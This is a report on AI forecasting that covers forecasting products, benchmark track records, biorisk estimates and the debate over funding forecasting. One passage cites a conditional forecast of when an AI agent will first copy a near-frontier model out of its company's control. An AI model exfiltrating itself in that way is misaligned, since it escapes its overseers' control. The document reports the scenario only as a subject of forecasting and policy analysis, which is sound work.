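A company can ask an AI system about matters it would never put on a public site. FutureSearch's product documentation, *Forecast*, tells customers to supply facts that a web search can't find. In its example, a forecast of how many subscribers a firm would have if it kept its price unchanged ranged from 660 to 22,000. After the customer added two sentences about current subscribers, cancellations and new sign-ups, the range narrowed to 1,900 to 2,480. An AI company could use the same method to forecast failures of its own models without asking staff to leak anything to a market.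 The public would learn from the forecast only if the company published it.

The hospitals would still face a free-rider problem in finding out whether the forecasts are accurate. Testing a system on hospital outages means writing many questions about them, waiting for the questions to resolve, and scoring the answers. This would cost far more than the forecasts themselves, and the results would be useful to all ten groups.

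Writing the questions is still hard. Even Metaculus, an experienced question writer, annulled 30 of the 327 questions (about 9%) in its spring bot tournament. It has automated writing and settling questions in MiniBench, a series of two-week contests, but expects the results to be somewhat noisier.

### Questions the tests barely reach

The spring bot tournament's questions all settled between January and May 2026, and ForecastBench's oldest human forecasts date from July 2024, so neither can yet show much about the accuracy of AI forecasts for 2035, let alone 2050. The two AI systems and the human superforecaster agreed closely on the question about colds, but close agreement doesn't make forecasts accurate, as the COVID-19 teams showed. Two AI systems that read the same websites, and may share underlying models, provide even less independent confirmation.

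Alexander doesn't fully trust the AI systems on such questions either. He asked both about a US–China treaty to slow AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system put the chance at 1% and Preseen's at 2.2%. He remained hopeful, arguing that the question was unlike those on which the systems have forecast well. He admits that this looks bad coming from someone who expects other people to be too stubborn to believe AI forecasts. But his doubt has a precedent, since top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

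Conditional forecasts would be the most valuable to policymakers, and several companies already sell them. FutureSearch's documentation includes one on when an AI agent will first copy a nearly state-of-the-art model out of a company's control. With no new law, the median forecast is August 2028. If the US requires incident reporting, an official investigator and live monitoring of the largest training runs, the median is October 2029. The company concludes that the law would delay the event by about thirteen and a half months.

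The Senate committee in the licensing example wanted this kind of answer, and no market offers it, but nobody will ever be able to check the difference between the two dates. The ranges are also wide and largely overlap, with 80% of the probability falling between 2027 and 2033 without the law and between 2027 and 2035 with it. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Alexander in November 2026 thought AI systems still trailed the best superforecasters, and expected a better test within months.

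FutureSearch's product answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities between 3% and 97%, because the company holds that even near-certain outcomes carry some doubt. This limit is a problem for forecasting rare disasters, though it may be recent or may not apply everywhere, since the company's system gave Alexander 1% on the treaty in July. If an accident would cost $10 billion and its true probability is 0.1%, the expected loss is $10 million, but a ministry that took a 3% forecast literally would plan for $300 million.

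Such a limit makes sense for a company trying to do well in contests. Answering 3% when the true probability is 0.1% worsens the expected Brier score by less than 0.001, while one confident mistake can ruin a company's results for the season. Since benchmarks hardly reward accuracy about very small risks, companies have little reason to improve it. A sponsor who cares about such risks would have to ask for a different product and a test that uses a logarithmic score.

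The tests also depend on people continuing to forecast. ForecastBench takes its market questions from four platforms where humans bet or post probabilities, and it uses the platforms' prices to measure how difficult the questions are. One of the four, RAND's, closed in 2026. If cheap AI forecasts led funders to drop the remaining human sites, it would become harder to check whether the AI forecasts were any good.

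### Who pays for the machines

Start-ups build many of the AI forecasting systems, and they earn money from customers and, in some cases, from trading. Alexander met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. The founder didn't expect to repeat this, because the easy profits were gone and similar systems had begun to compete with his. Trading income also pays only for forecasts of events that already have a market, not for the neglected questions.

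AI companies also contribute. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donate towards the cost of running models in Metaculus's bot tournaments, according to Metaculus (2026), and xAI and Google DeepMind enter their own systems in ForecastBench. These companies gain from evidence that their models forecast well. Most AI forecasters run on models made by companies whose products might cause an AI disaster. There is no sign that this conflict of interest has biased any forecast, but a sponsor could guard against bias by comparing answers from systems built on different companies' models.

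The sellers publish forecasts largely out of goodwill. FutureSearch posts some of its forecasts with the reasoning and sources, including the one about a model escaping, and Preseen posts some of its own. Both have more to gain from selling accurate answers privately than from maintaining a public list of AI risks for a decade.

That leaves foundations and governments to pay for testing, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded tournaments that compare language models with people. Suppose a foundation wanted to test whether AI systems can forecast AI risks, and wrote 300 questions that would resolve within two years. Running a system like FutureSearch's once on all 300 would cost about $2,400. Asking 60 superforecasters the same questions at LEAP's rates would cost about $270,000, excluding prizes and staff.

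## How accurate have these forecasts of AI been

Anyone who pays to test how well AI systems forecast AI risk will want a record of human forecasts for comparison. People have made checkable forecasts about AI since at least 2021, and enough of these have resolved to show that most forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is much harder to tell whether the same people underestimate or overestimate the risk of disasters.

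### Reading a track record

The simplest comparison is with a rule that needs no forecaster, such as "nothing will change" or "the trend will continue". Suppose AI systems scored 20% on a test last year and 30% this year, and a panel forecasts 36% for next year. If the score turns out to be 40%, the panel's forecast looks good, but extending the trend in a straight line would have given exactly 40%.

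Comparing people who answered the same questions at the same time, as IARPA did with its university teams, also helps, because a forecaster who picks easy questions will look skilful. Another check is calibration. Forecasts of a test score usually come as a range, and about nine in ten results should fall inside a forecaster's 90% ranges.

These checks work best on many unrelated questions, which are hard to find in AI. Ten forecasts of AI test scores for the same December mostly depend on how fast AI improves that year, so together they are little more informative than a single forecast.

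### Four benchmarks in 2021

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, used money from Open Philanthropy to commission forecasts on Hypermind, the site Servan-Schreiber runs. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by the end of June in each of the next four years. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool spread over the four years, with larger payouts for the later dates. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI Forecasting One Year In*, reports the first results:

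| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (actions in videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The best score on the MATH benchmark in 2021 was 6.9%. Forecasters expected the best score to pass 50% in 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high, but it passed 50% in 2022. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

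The forecasters may have done badly because the site limited how wide a distribution they could enter, or because they didn't try very hard. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group he chose for its record and its interest in AI, and its members had no such limit. Their forecast for MATH in 2026 put the 50.3% already reached at about the 75th percentile.

The best-known example of forecasters underestimating AI, the 12.7% forecast for MATH, depends on the question's deadline. The result that exceeded the forecast came out on the day the question closed, and the best score until then was about 7%. If Steinhardt had set the deadline one day earlier, the forecast would have been slightly too high.

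*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) compares the forecasts Steinhardt registered for June 2023 with those of other groups. The actual scores, 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU, fell near the middle of his distributions and those of the Metaculus crowd, which did slightly better than he did. Hypermind's forecasters got MATH about right but again put MMLU far too low, even though they had a month more information than the others and Steinhardt had said publicly that their MMLU forecast looked low. Combining two existing techniques should already have produced a higher MMLU score than they forecast.

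That is a good result for Metaculus, but it rests on two questions about closely related systems. One participant in the Hypermind contest later said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score many months before the public did, so the forecast did not reflect what he knew.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest scored comparison of experts and superforecasters on AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and were rewarded for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had settled, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the results.

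Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everybody's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, giving weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but not that it beat the trend rule. A sponsor could have had much of this accuracy free by using the rules, which did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

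The AI questions were different. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

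If the four outcomes were unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the results would favour the experts by 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast language models improved. In the extreme case where they were one event, only the Olympiad result would count, and it favours the experts by less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between. The results support the conclusion that the experts understood AI progress better, but less strongly than four independent misses would.

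The superforecasters may also have been slow to notice new results. Steinhardt points out that in the first stage of the tournament, their 95th percentile forecast for the MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, although a model reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. They later raised their forecasts. One participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning against underestimating progress.

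Forecasters in the same tournament were too optimistic about climate technology, so their underestimates of AI progress did not come from a general pessimism about new technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were at least 30 times too high.

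### A survey of enthusiasts

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast AI's progress during 2025. According to the research group Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 421 people answered. Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. This group was therefore more likely than most to overestimate AI.

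| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: AI research tasks (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
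| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on two of the five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. On all five it was much closer than a forecast of no change. OpenAI's o3 model soon made some of the 2024 figures out of date by raising SWE-Bench to 71.7% and FrontierMath to 24%, but the forecasters still beat a forecast of no change from those scores.

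The large miss on revenue is harder to explain. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year. The survey's starting figure used OpenAI's sales from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. On the Cybench question, some respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores that might make their models look dangerous.

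The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.258, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions, all settled by one company's judgment, can't show that forecasters lack skill at this. But the biggest error was on the weapons question, the one closest to a catastrophe.

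People who expected transformative AI before 2030 made slightly less accurate forecasts of 2025 than people who expected it later, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### LEAP's forecasts so far

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is only in its second year, so most of its questions are still open, but events have already overtaken some of its forecasts. In a survey that closed on December 20, 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The miss was embarrassing, but it came down to a few problems. A reader commented that the hard set had only 15. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier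 models had between them already solved three.

The evaluation group METR measures the length of software tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists for the longest task a model would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. From a starting point of 1.5 hours, experts forecast 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

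Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores these and other forecasts, including some of his own as a panelist. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected, but it had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

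Questions like these make forecasters look worse than they are until the deadline passes. The best score on a benchmark can only go up, so a panel's forecast for December can be proven too low as early as May, but it can't be proven too high until December. A list of forecasts that have already failed will therefore contain mostly underestimates, whatever the panel's real bias. The work-use forecast avoids this problem because its deadline has passed. It was also too low, but by less than two percentage points.

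Cotra's review of her own forecasts, in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), has the same limitation. She made the forecasts in January and scored ten of them five months before the year ended. By March, her forecast for METR's task lengths already looked too conservative. She was less sure about her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, which she at first thought had clearly failed.

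### The Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven mathematical problems, and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved another, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

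Hardly anyone had forecast this. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would do so by the end of 2027. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 put the chance for that year at 5%.

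The 5% estimate was roughly consistent with the panel's 60%, which works out at about 6% a year over fifteen years if the chance is the same every year. The mistake seems to have been treating the chance as steady while the systems were improving quickly. Forecasters can easily make the same mistake with AI accidents, because spreading a risk evenly over the years to 2050 underestimates it in some years and overestimates it in others.

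A 5% forecast should come true one time in twenty, so this miss alone is weak evidence of poor forecasting. It is more worrying after the XPT, where superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that then occurred. Settlement is also a problem, because nobody has claimed the prizes, and a question that resolved only when the Clay institute paid would still be open.

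### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters expected AI to progress faster than it has. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes AI companies automating their own research and reaching superintelligence within about two and a half years. In February 2026, two of its writers checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. The scenario predicted a top SWE-Bench score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual top score was 74.5%. It also predicted that OpenAI would be worth $500 billion in June, which happened in October. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

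Public figures often do worse. *2025 in AI predictions* judged most of a dozen predictions about 2025 too optimistic about AI. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium problem that year, which was one year too early. Another expected a score of 75% on a hard exam where the best model reached 37.2%. According to the review, people who make bold short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI, so they are not a fair sample of forecasters.

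Forecasters have also overestimated some things that depend on more than test scores. Those in the Hypermind contest expected models' resistance to altered images to improve faster than it did. The AI Digest respondents' forecast for the number of Americans who would name technology as the country's top problem was more than three times the actual number.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) disputes the idea that everyone underestimates AI. He compares benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models can handle with what OpenAI and Google report from their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolations in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. If he is right, a panel could forecast every benchmark perfectly and still badly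 overestimate what AI can do in an office.

### Should a sponsor adjust the forecasts?

There is fairly strong evidence that forecasters underestimate AI test scores. The pattern appears among Hypermind's paid forecasters, superforecasters, academic experts and enthusiasts, and in several different years, though the AI Digest group's forecasts were close to the actual scores. Todd offers two explanations based on his own mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he forecast something between the faster trend and the older, slower one, but the faster one continued. He also misjudged how scores grow. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year, someone who expects it to keep gaining two points a year will forecast 10% three years later, while someone who expects it to keep doubling will forecast 32%.

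The XPT results suggest another explanation. Assuming that little will change works very well on most subjects, and superforecasters earned their title on questions where it does, but it leads to poor forecasts of fast-moving AI benchmarks.

Some experts who spoke to Alexander don't think there is a problem. Their position is defensible if related misses count as one surprise, because nearly all the misses since 2024 could come from underestimating how fast language models would improve. Forecasters are also adjusting. In LEAP's first survey, its superforecasters expected less from AI than its experts did, but by spring 2026 they expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

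AI benchmark scores, revenue and use at work have exceeded forecasts, but public alarm has not, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by 2026. A sponsor could reasonably raise a panel's forecasts of benchmark scores, or at least ask for a simple trend line beside them, but raising its forecasts of harm by the same amount would be a mistake.

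### AI and biological risk

Underestimating AI's abilities could matter most for the risk of engineered diseases. For the 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

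Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but it had already done so by the time the institute published the study. Taken literally, their answers imply that the risk had by then risen fivefold, from at least 300 expected deaths a year to at least 1,500.

Another possibility is that the experts had put too much weight on the test. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helps people do laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the outcome. Superforecasters came closer than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, according to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They also said that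 if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the chance of an outbreak would only double.

The specialists expected AI to do well on a written test later than it did, and the generalists better predicted how much it helped with lab work. But the trial used models from mid-2025, so its reassuring result is already old. A sponsor who wants to track this risk would do better to repeat the trial every year and have people forecast the results than to keep asking for estimates like the 0.3%.

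Waiting to see whether an epidemic happens won't settle which estimate is right. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% if the true risk is 0.3% a year and 86% if it is 1.5%. Ten years without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1, and it would take almost 250 such years to favour it by 20 to 1.

### One per cent or five?

Suppose one forecaster gives each of many unrelated AI dangers a 1% chance and another gives each a 5% chance. A sponsor who wants no more than a one in twenty chance of picking the wrong forecaster, whichever is right, needs about 180 settled questions. About two of the 180 events will happen if the first forecaster is right, and about nine if the second is. Her best rule is to believe the second forecaster if five or more happen.

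The test is much weaker with only 38 questions, the number that had settled in the XPT. If none of the 38 events happened, that would favour the 1% forecaster by about 5 to 1, but there would still be a 14% chance of that result if the 5% forecaster were right.

AI dangers are also correlated, which makes the two forecasters much harder to tell apart. Suppose the second forecaster's 5% comes from a 10% chance that AI progress gets out of hand and half of the dangers strike, and a 90% chance that none do. The first forecaster reasons the same way but puts the chance of progress getting out of hand at only 2%. If all 180 deadlines pass and none of the dangers strike, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 0.98 to 0.90, or 1.09 to 1, so the sponsor has paid for 180 questions and learned almost nothing about which forecaster to believe.

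The institute's XPT gave little basis for choosing between forecasts of existential risk by the forecasters' accuracy on ordinary questions. Participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on existential risks. Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and four months of discussion, with prizes for good arguments, hardly moved either side (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

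Nearer events related to a distant risk can give a little more evidence about whether superforecasters or experts are right, if the two groups disagree about those events. The XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1, at least on the speed of AI progress. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

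## Did the forecasts change decisions, and who still pays

An accurate forecast can still waste its sponsor's money if nobody acts on it. In 2026, people who fund, sell and make forecasts argued publicly about whether money had been wasted this way, shortly after the largest donor, Coefficient Giving, closed its forecasting fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

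### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy made its first forecasting grants in 2015 and later gave forecasting its own budget. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting* lists 31 grants worth more than $44 million by 2025. Roughly half of that money went to Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute.

Open Philanthropy's records show five grants to Metaculus, three of them to develop its platform. The Forecasting Research Institute's largest award is listed in Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support*, and *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a separate grant for the LEAP panel. *Swift Centre Forecasting Workshops* records a much smaller grant to teach forecasting to British policymakers. It went to the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a non-profit that forecasts for clients.

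| Recipient | Purpose | Amount | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Developing the platform | $11,250,000 | Forecasting |
| Metaculus | An AI forecasting tournament | $100,000 | Forecasting |
| Metaculus | Tournaments comparing language models with people | $532,400 | AI risk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | General support for three years from 2025 | $10,080,000 | Forecasting |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The LEAP panel, for two years | $1,071,000 | AI risk |
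| Forecasting Research Institute | Three smaller awards | $285,000 | Forecasting |
| Swift Centre | Workshops for UK policymakers | $200,000 | Forecasting |

One of two larger figures circulating on the Effective Altruism Forum is that the fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. That is plausible, since the institute's $10.08 million makes up nearly two-thirds of it. But the institute's money covers three years, and spreading it evenly brings the fund's 2025 spending to about $9 million.

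The other figure is that donors connected to effective altruism have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. It comes from *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026), a post by Marcus Abramovitch. Coefficient Giving's share can't be much more than $70 million, even if the $44 million excludes all the 2025 grants and the fund had spent another $10 million in 2026. Other donors would have had to give the remaining $30 million. Abramovitch includes investments in companies such as Manifold, so his total could be right, but he doesn't itemise it.

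Some of his smaller figures are less reliable. He writes that the institute received tens of millions, but the grants in the table total $11.4 million, plus a 2022 award. He also wrote that the Swift Centre had received millions, which Abramovitch agreed to correct after the centre's head denied it. Yet EA Forum's *Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting* records $2 million from the Future Fund by July 2022. The Future Fund belonged to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November, so the centre may not have kept all of the money.

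### What closed and what continues

The fund's last big project was a call for AI systems that forecast or help people reason. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* offered a total of $8–10 million, with typical grants of $100,000 to $1 million. Besides AI forecasters, it covered tools that would break a vague policy question into answerable parts or explain a forecast to an official. Applications closed in early February 2026, and on February 25 Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund and would support fewer of the projects than planned.

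The call already stated that forecasts have to be useful. It gave the example of a candidate's chances rising from 45% to 60%, which doesn't tell most people what to do. But it also listed seven signs of a strong application and named two that applicants could most easily do without. The first was either experience with important decision-makers or evidence that they wanted the project, and the second was a focus on global catastrophes. A project could therefore win money for a better forecaster without showing that anyone wanted its forecasts.

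Coefficient Giving says that the fund has been inactive since March 30, but that the organization still makes "key forecasting grants" through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gives no reason for the closure.

The closure has a limited effect on forecasts of AI risk. As the table shows, LEAP and the tournaments between people and language models already drew on the AI budget. The institute's general grant should last until about early 2028. Abramovitch, who welcomed the closure, still expects Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in both 2026 and 2027.

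LEAP's funding is less secure than the institute's. If every panelist answered every survey, the $1,071,000 would pay for fewer than 15 surveys, even with nothing spent on prizes or salaries. At one survey every six weeks, the money would last about 20 months, and the institute wants to run the panel for three years. Craig Falls, a private donor, also contributes, but the panel will probably need more funding before it ends.

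General forecasting platforms are at greater risk of losing funding, because their proposals now compete with AI safety projects. A grantmaker at an AI fund can easily see why it's useful to forecast how often AI helps people attack computer networks, but may see little use in maintaining a website that also covers elections and volcanoes. One forum participant thought the new arrangement would make forecasting grants more useful, because other funds would presumably judge them by the same criteria as their other grants. That seems right for individual projects, but the arrangement could leave nobody responsible for funding a platform that many projects each need a little.

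### The other payers

Funding for AI safety in general is growing quickly. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a summer 2026 digest, lists what 11 funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Its estimates for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total, though some money appears twice and many of the figures are guesses. The largest newcomer is the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, with an expected $250 million. The bulletin doesn't mention forecasting in its descriptions of what each funder supports. One percent of the $1.8 billion would be more than the forecasting fund granted in 2025.

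Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, pays for forecasting. According to its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community*, the charity is helping the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a security think tank, start a forecasting programme and bring its methods into NATO governments. The programme covers strategic risks in general, so it will have to divide its attention between AI and other subjects such as Russia and China.

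AI companies also buy forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute and the Swift Centre both say they have worked with leading AI companies, and one forum participant says the companies pay the institute for forecasts and use them to plan their safety measures. A company that commissions a forecast about its own model can keep it secret, so the public may never see the alarming ones. A foundation could offer to pay part of the cost if the company agrees to publish the forecast within a year.

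The risk-forecasting group Sentinel gives its results away. Each week it searches millions of news items and tens of thousands of online discussion groups for signs of a coming catastrophe and estimates the probabilities of the top risks. Its head describes this work in *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* but does not name its backers.

### The case for stopping

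In his post, Abramovitch compares forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose enthusiasts go looking for a problem to solve. He mainly objects that funders spent the money on platforms, software and research on forecasting methods. If forecasts were really useful, he argues, funders would mostly pay teams to answer important questions, or subsidise markets on them. He can name hens that no longer live in cages and the roughly 200,000 lives that the Against Malaria Foundation has saved, but not a decision that a forecast clearly improved. He thinks funders keep paying because forecasting is an enjoyable game and part of their community's culture.

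Abramovitch's argument goes against his own interests in one way, because he was once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold and would gain status if people valued forecasting skill. He also has interests that favor the argument. He works at Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work with AI, and chooses grants for animal welfare, which competes with forecasting for some of the same donors.

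His critics have a clearer stake in the debate. One is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which received over $11 million from the fund's parent. Another heads the Swift Centre, which sells forecasting to clients. The third, a superforecaster and grantmaker at Founders Pledge, investigated its recent grant to a security think tank. All three declared their positions and agreed with part of the post.

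The Swift Centre's head thinks that forecasting has received too much money, nearly all of it for platforms and research. He would spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on keeping sites like Metaculus running. He disagrees about the conclusion, because donors hardly ever paid to help a particular institution with a particular decision. The grants in the table support his point, since less than 1% of the money was for teaching policymakers. But Open Philanthropy also funded INFER, the platform for US government users that later became RAND's, and part of the institute's grant is for making forecasts more relevant to policy.

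The Founders Pledge grantmaker separates four purposes that Abramovitch treats as one. A grant can make forecasts more accurate, spread the habit of forecasting, bring forecasting into an influential institution, or pay for good public forecasts. The grantmaker sees little point in more accuracy, because he thinks no important institution would act differently on a forecast of 63% than on one of 65%. He values the work an institution must do to get a forecast, such as agreeing on the question and finding out where its staff disagree. People he interviewed about the think tank's programme mostly saw the forecasts as a by-product.

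If he is right, a ministry that buys an $8 forecast from an AI system gets the number without the argument that would have helped it. But his view would also make the programme harder to evaluate, because although anyone can score a forecast, improvements in how officials argue go unrecorded unless someone sets out to measure them.

Abramovitch also says that funders who back long shots have to stop when none of them succeeds. A lack of successes proves less when each grant was less likely to succeed. If each of Open Philanthropy's 31 grants had an independent 5% chance of a big success, there would be a 20% chance that none succeeded. If each had a 10% chance, there would be a 4% chance. Several of the grants went to the same few organisations, so they were not independent, which makes their shared failure weaker evidence. The Founders Pledge grantmaker adds that too little time has passed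 to judge. That is easier to accept for LEAP, which started in 2025, than for Metaculus.

### What missing buyers prove

Abramovitch's point about buyers doesn't account for free riding. Even if an estimate of AI outages were valuable, none of the ten hospital groups would buy it, because each would wait for the others to do so. We can therefore infer almost nothing about the estimate's value from the lack of a buyer.

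His point is stronger for forecasts that one organisation can keep to itself. An AI company that wants to know whether its next model will help criminals gets the whole benefit of a private answer, so if no company paid for one, that would suggest the answers were not worth much. But companies do pay, and the Swift Centre says it earns most of its income from such projects. This suggests that some forecasts are useful and that those forecasts don't need a donor.

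Free riding explains why people don't pay for a public forecast, but not why they ignore a free one. Free forecasts that go unread are therefore much better evidence of low value than forecasts without buyers. Examples include Kalshi's neglected COVID-19 prices and the rarely cited forecasts from the intelligence agencies' classified market.

A grant application that cites free riding should also name the people who would use the forecast and estimate what they would gain, because the free-riding argument can be made for a useless forecast as easily as for a good one. One participant in the forum debate wanted more people to answer his questions on Metaculus and said he would learn from the result, but he wouldn't pay for it. If a thousand people each valued the answer at $20, it would be worth $20,000 in total and still have no buyer. If he were the only person who valued it, a donor should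 not fund it.

Users don't need to gain much for the spending to pay off. Coefficient Giving made about $400 million of grants for AI safety in 2025, according to the funder bulletin. If forecasts had made that money 4% more effective, they would have repaid the $15.9 million. With the $1 billion it expects to give in 2026, a 1.6% improvement would be enough. The institute's chief executive similarly argues that it is reasonable to spend a small share of the billions going into AI policy on knowing more about AI. But forecasts still have to produce that gain, and they can also make decisions worse.

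### Six claimed uses

A forecast has changed a decision only if the decision would otherwise have been different. Participants in the forum debate offered these examples:

| Claimed use | Public evidence | Would the decision have been different? |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' rules on when a model needs stronger safeguards | The institute's word | Outsiders can't tell |
| A call for better AI benchmarks | The call cites the institute's tournament | Perhaps |
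| A UK minister's policy | The Swift Centre's word | Too early to know, because the work was still going on |
| Donors' spending on cultured meat | Published research | Plausibly, though a participant doubts that the change was an improvement |
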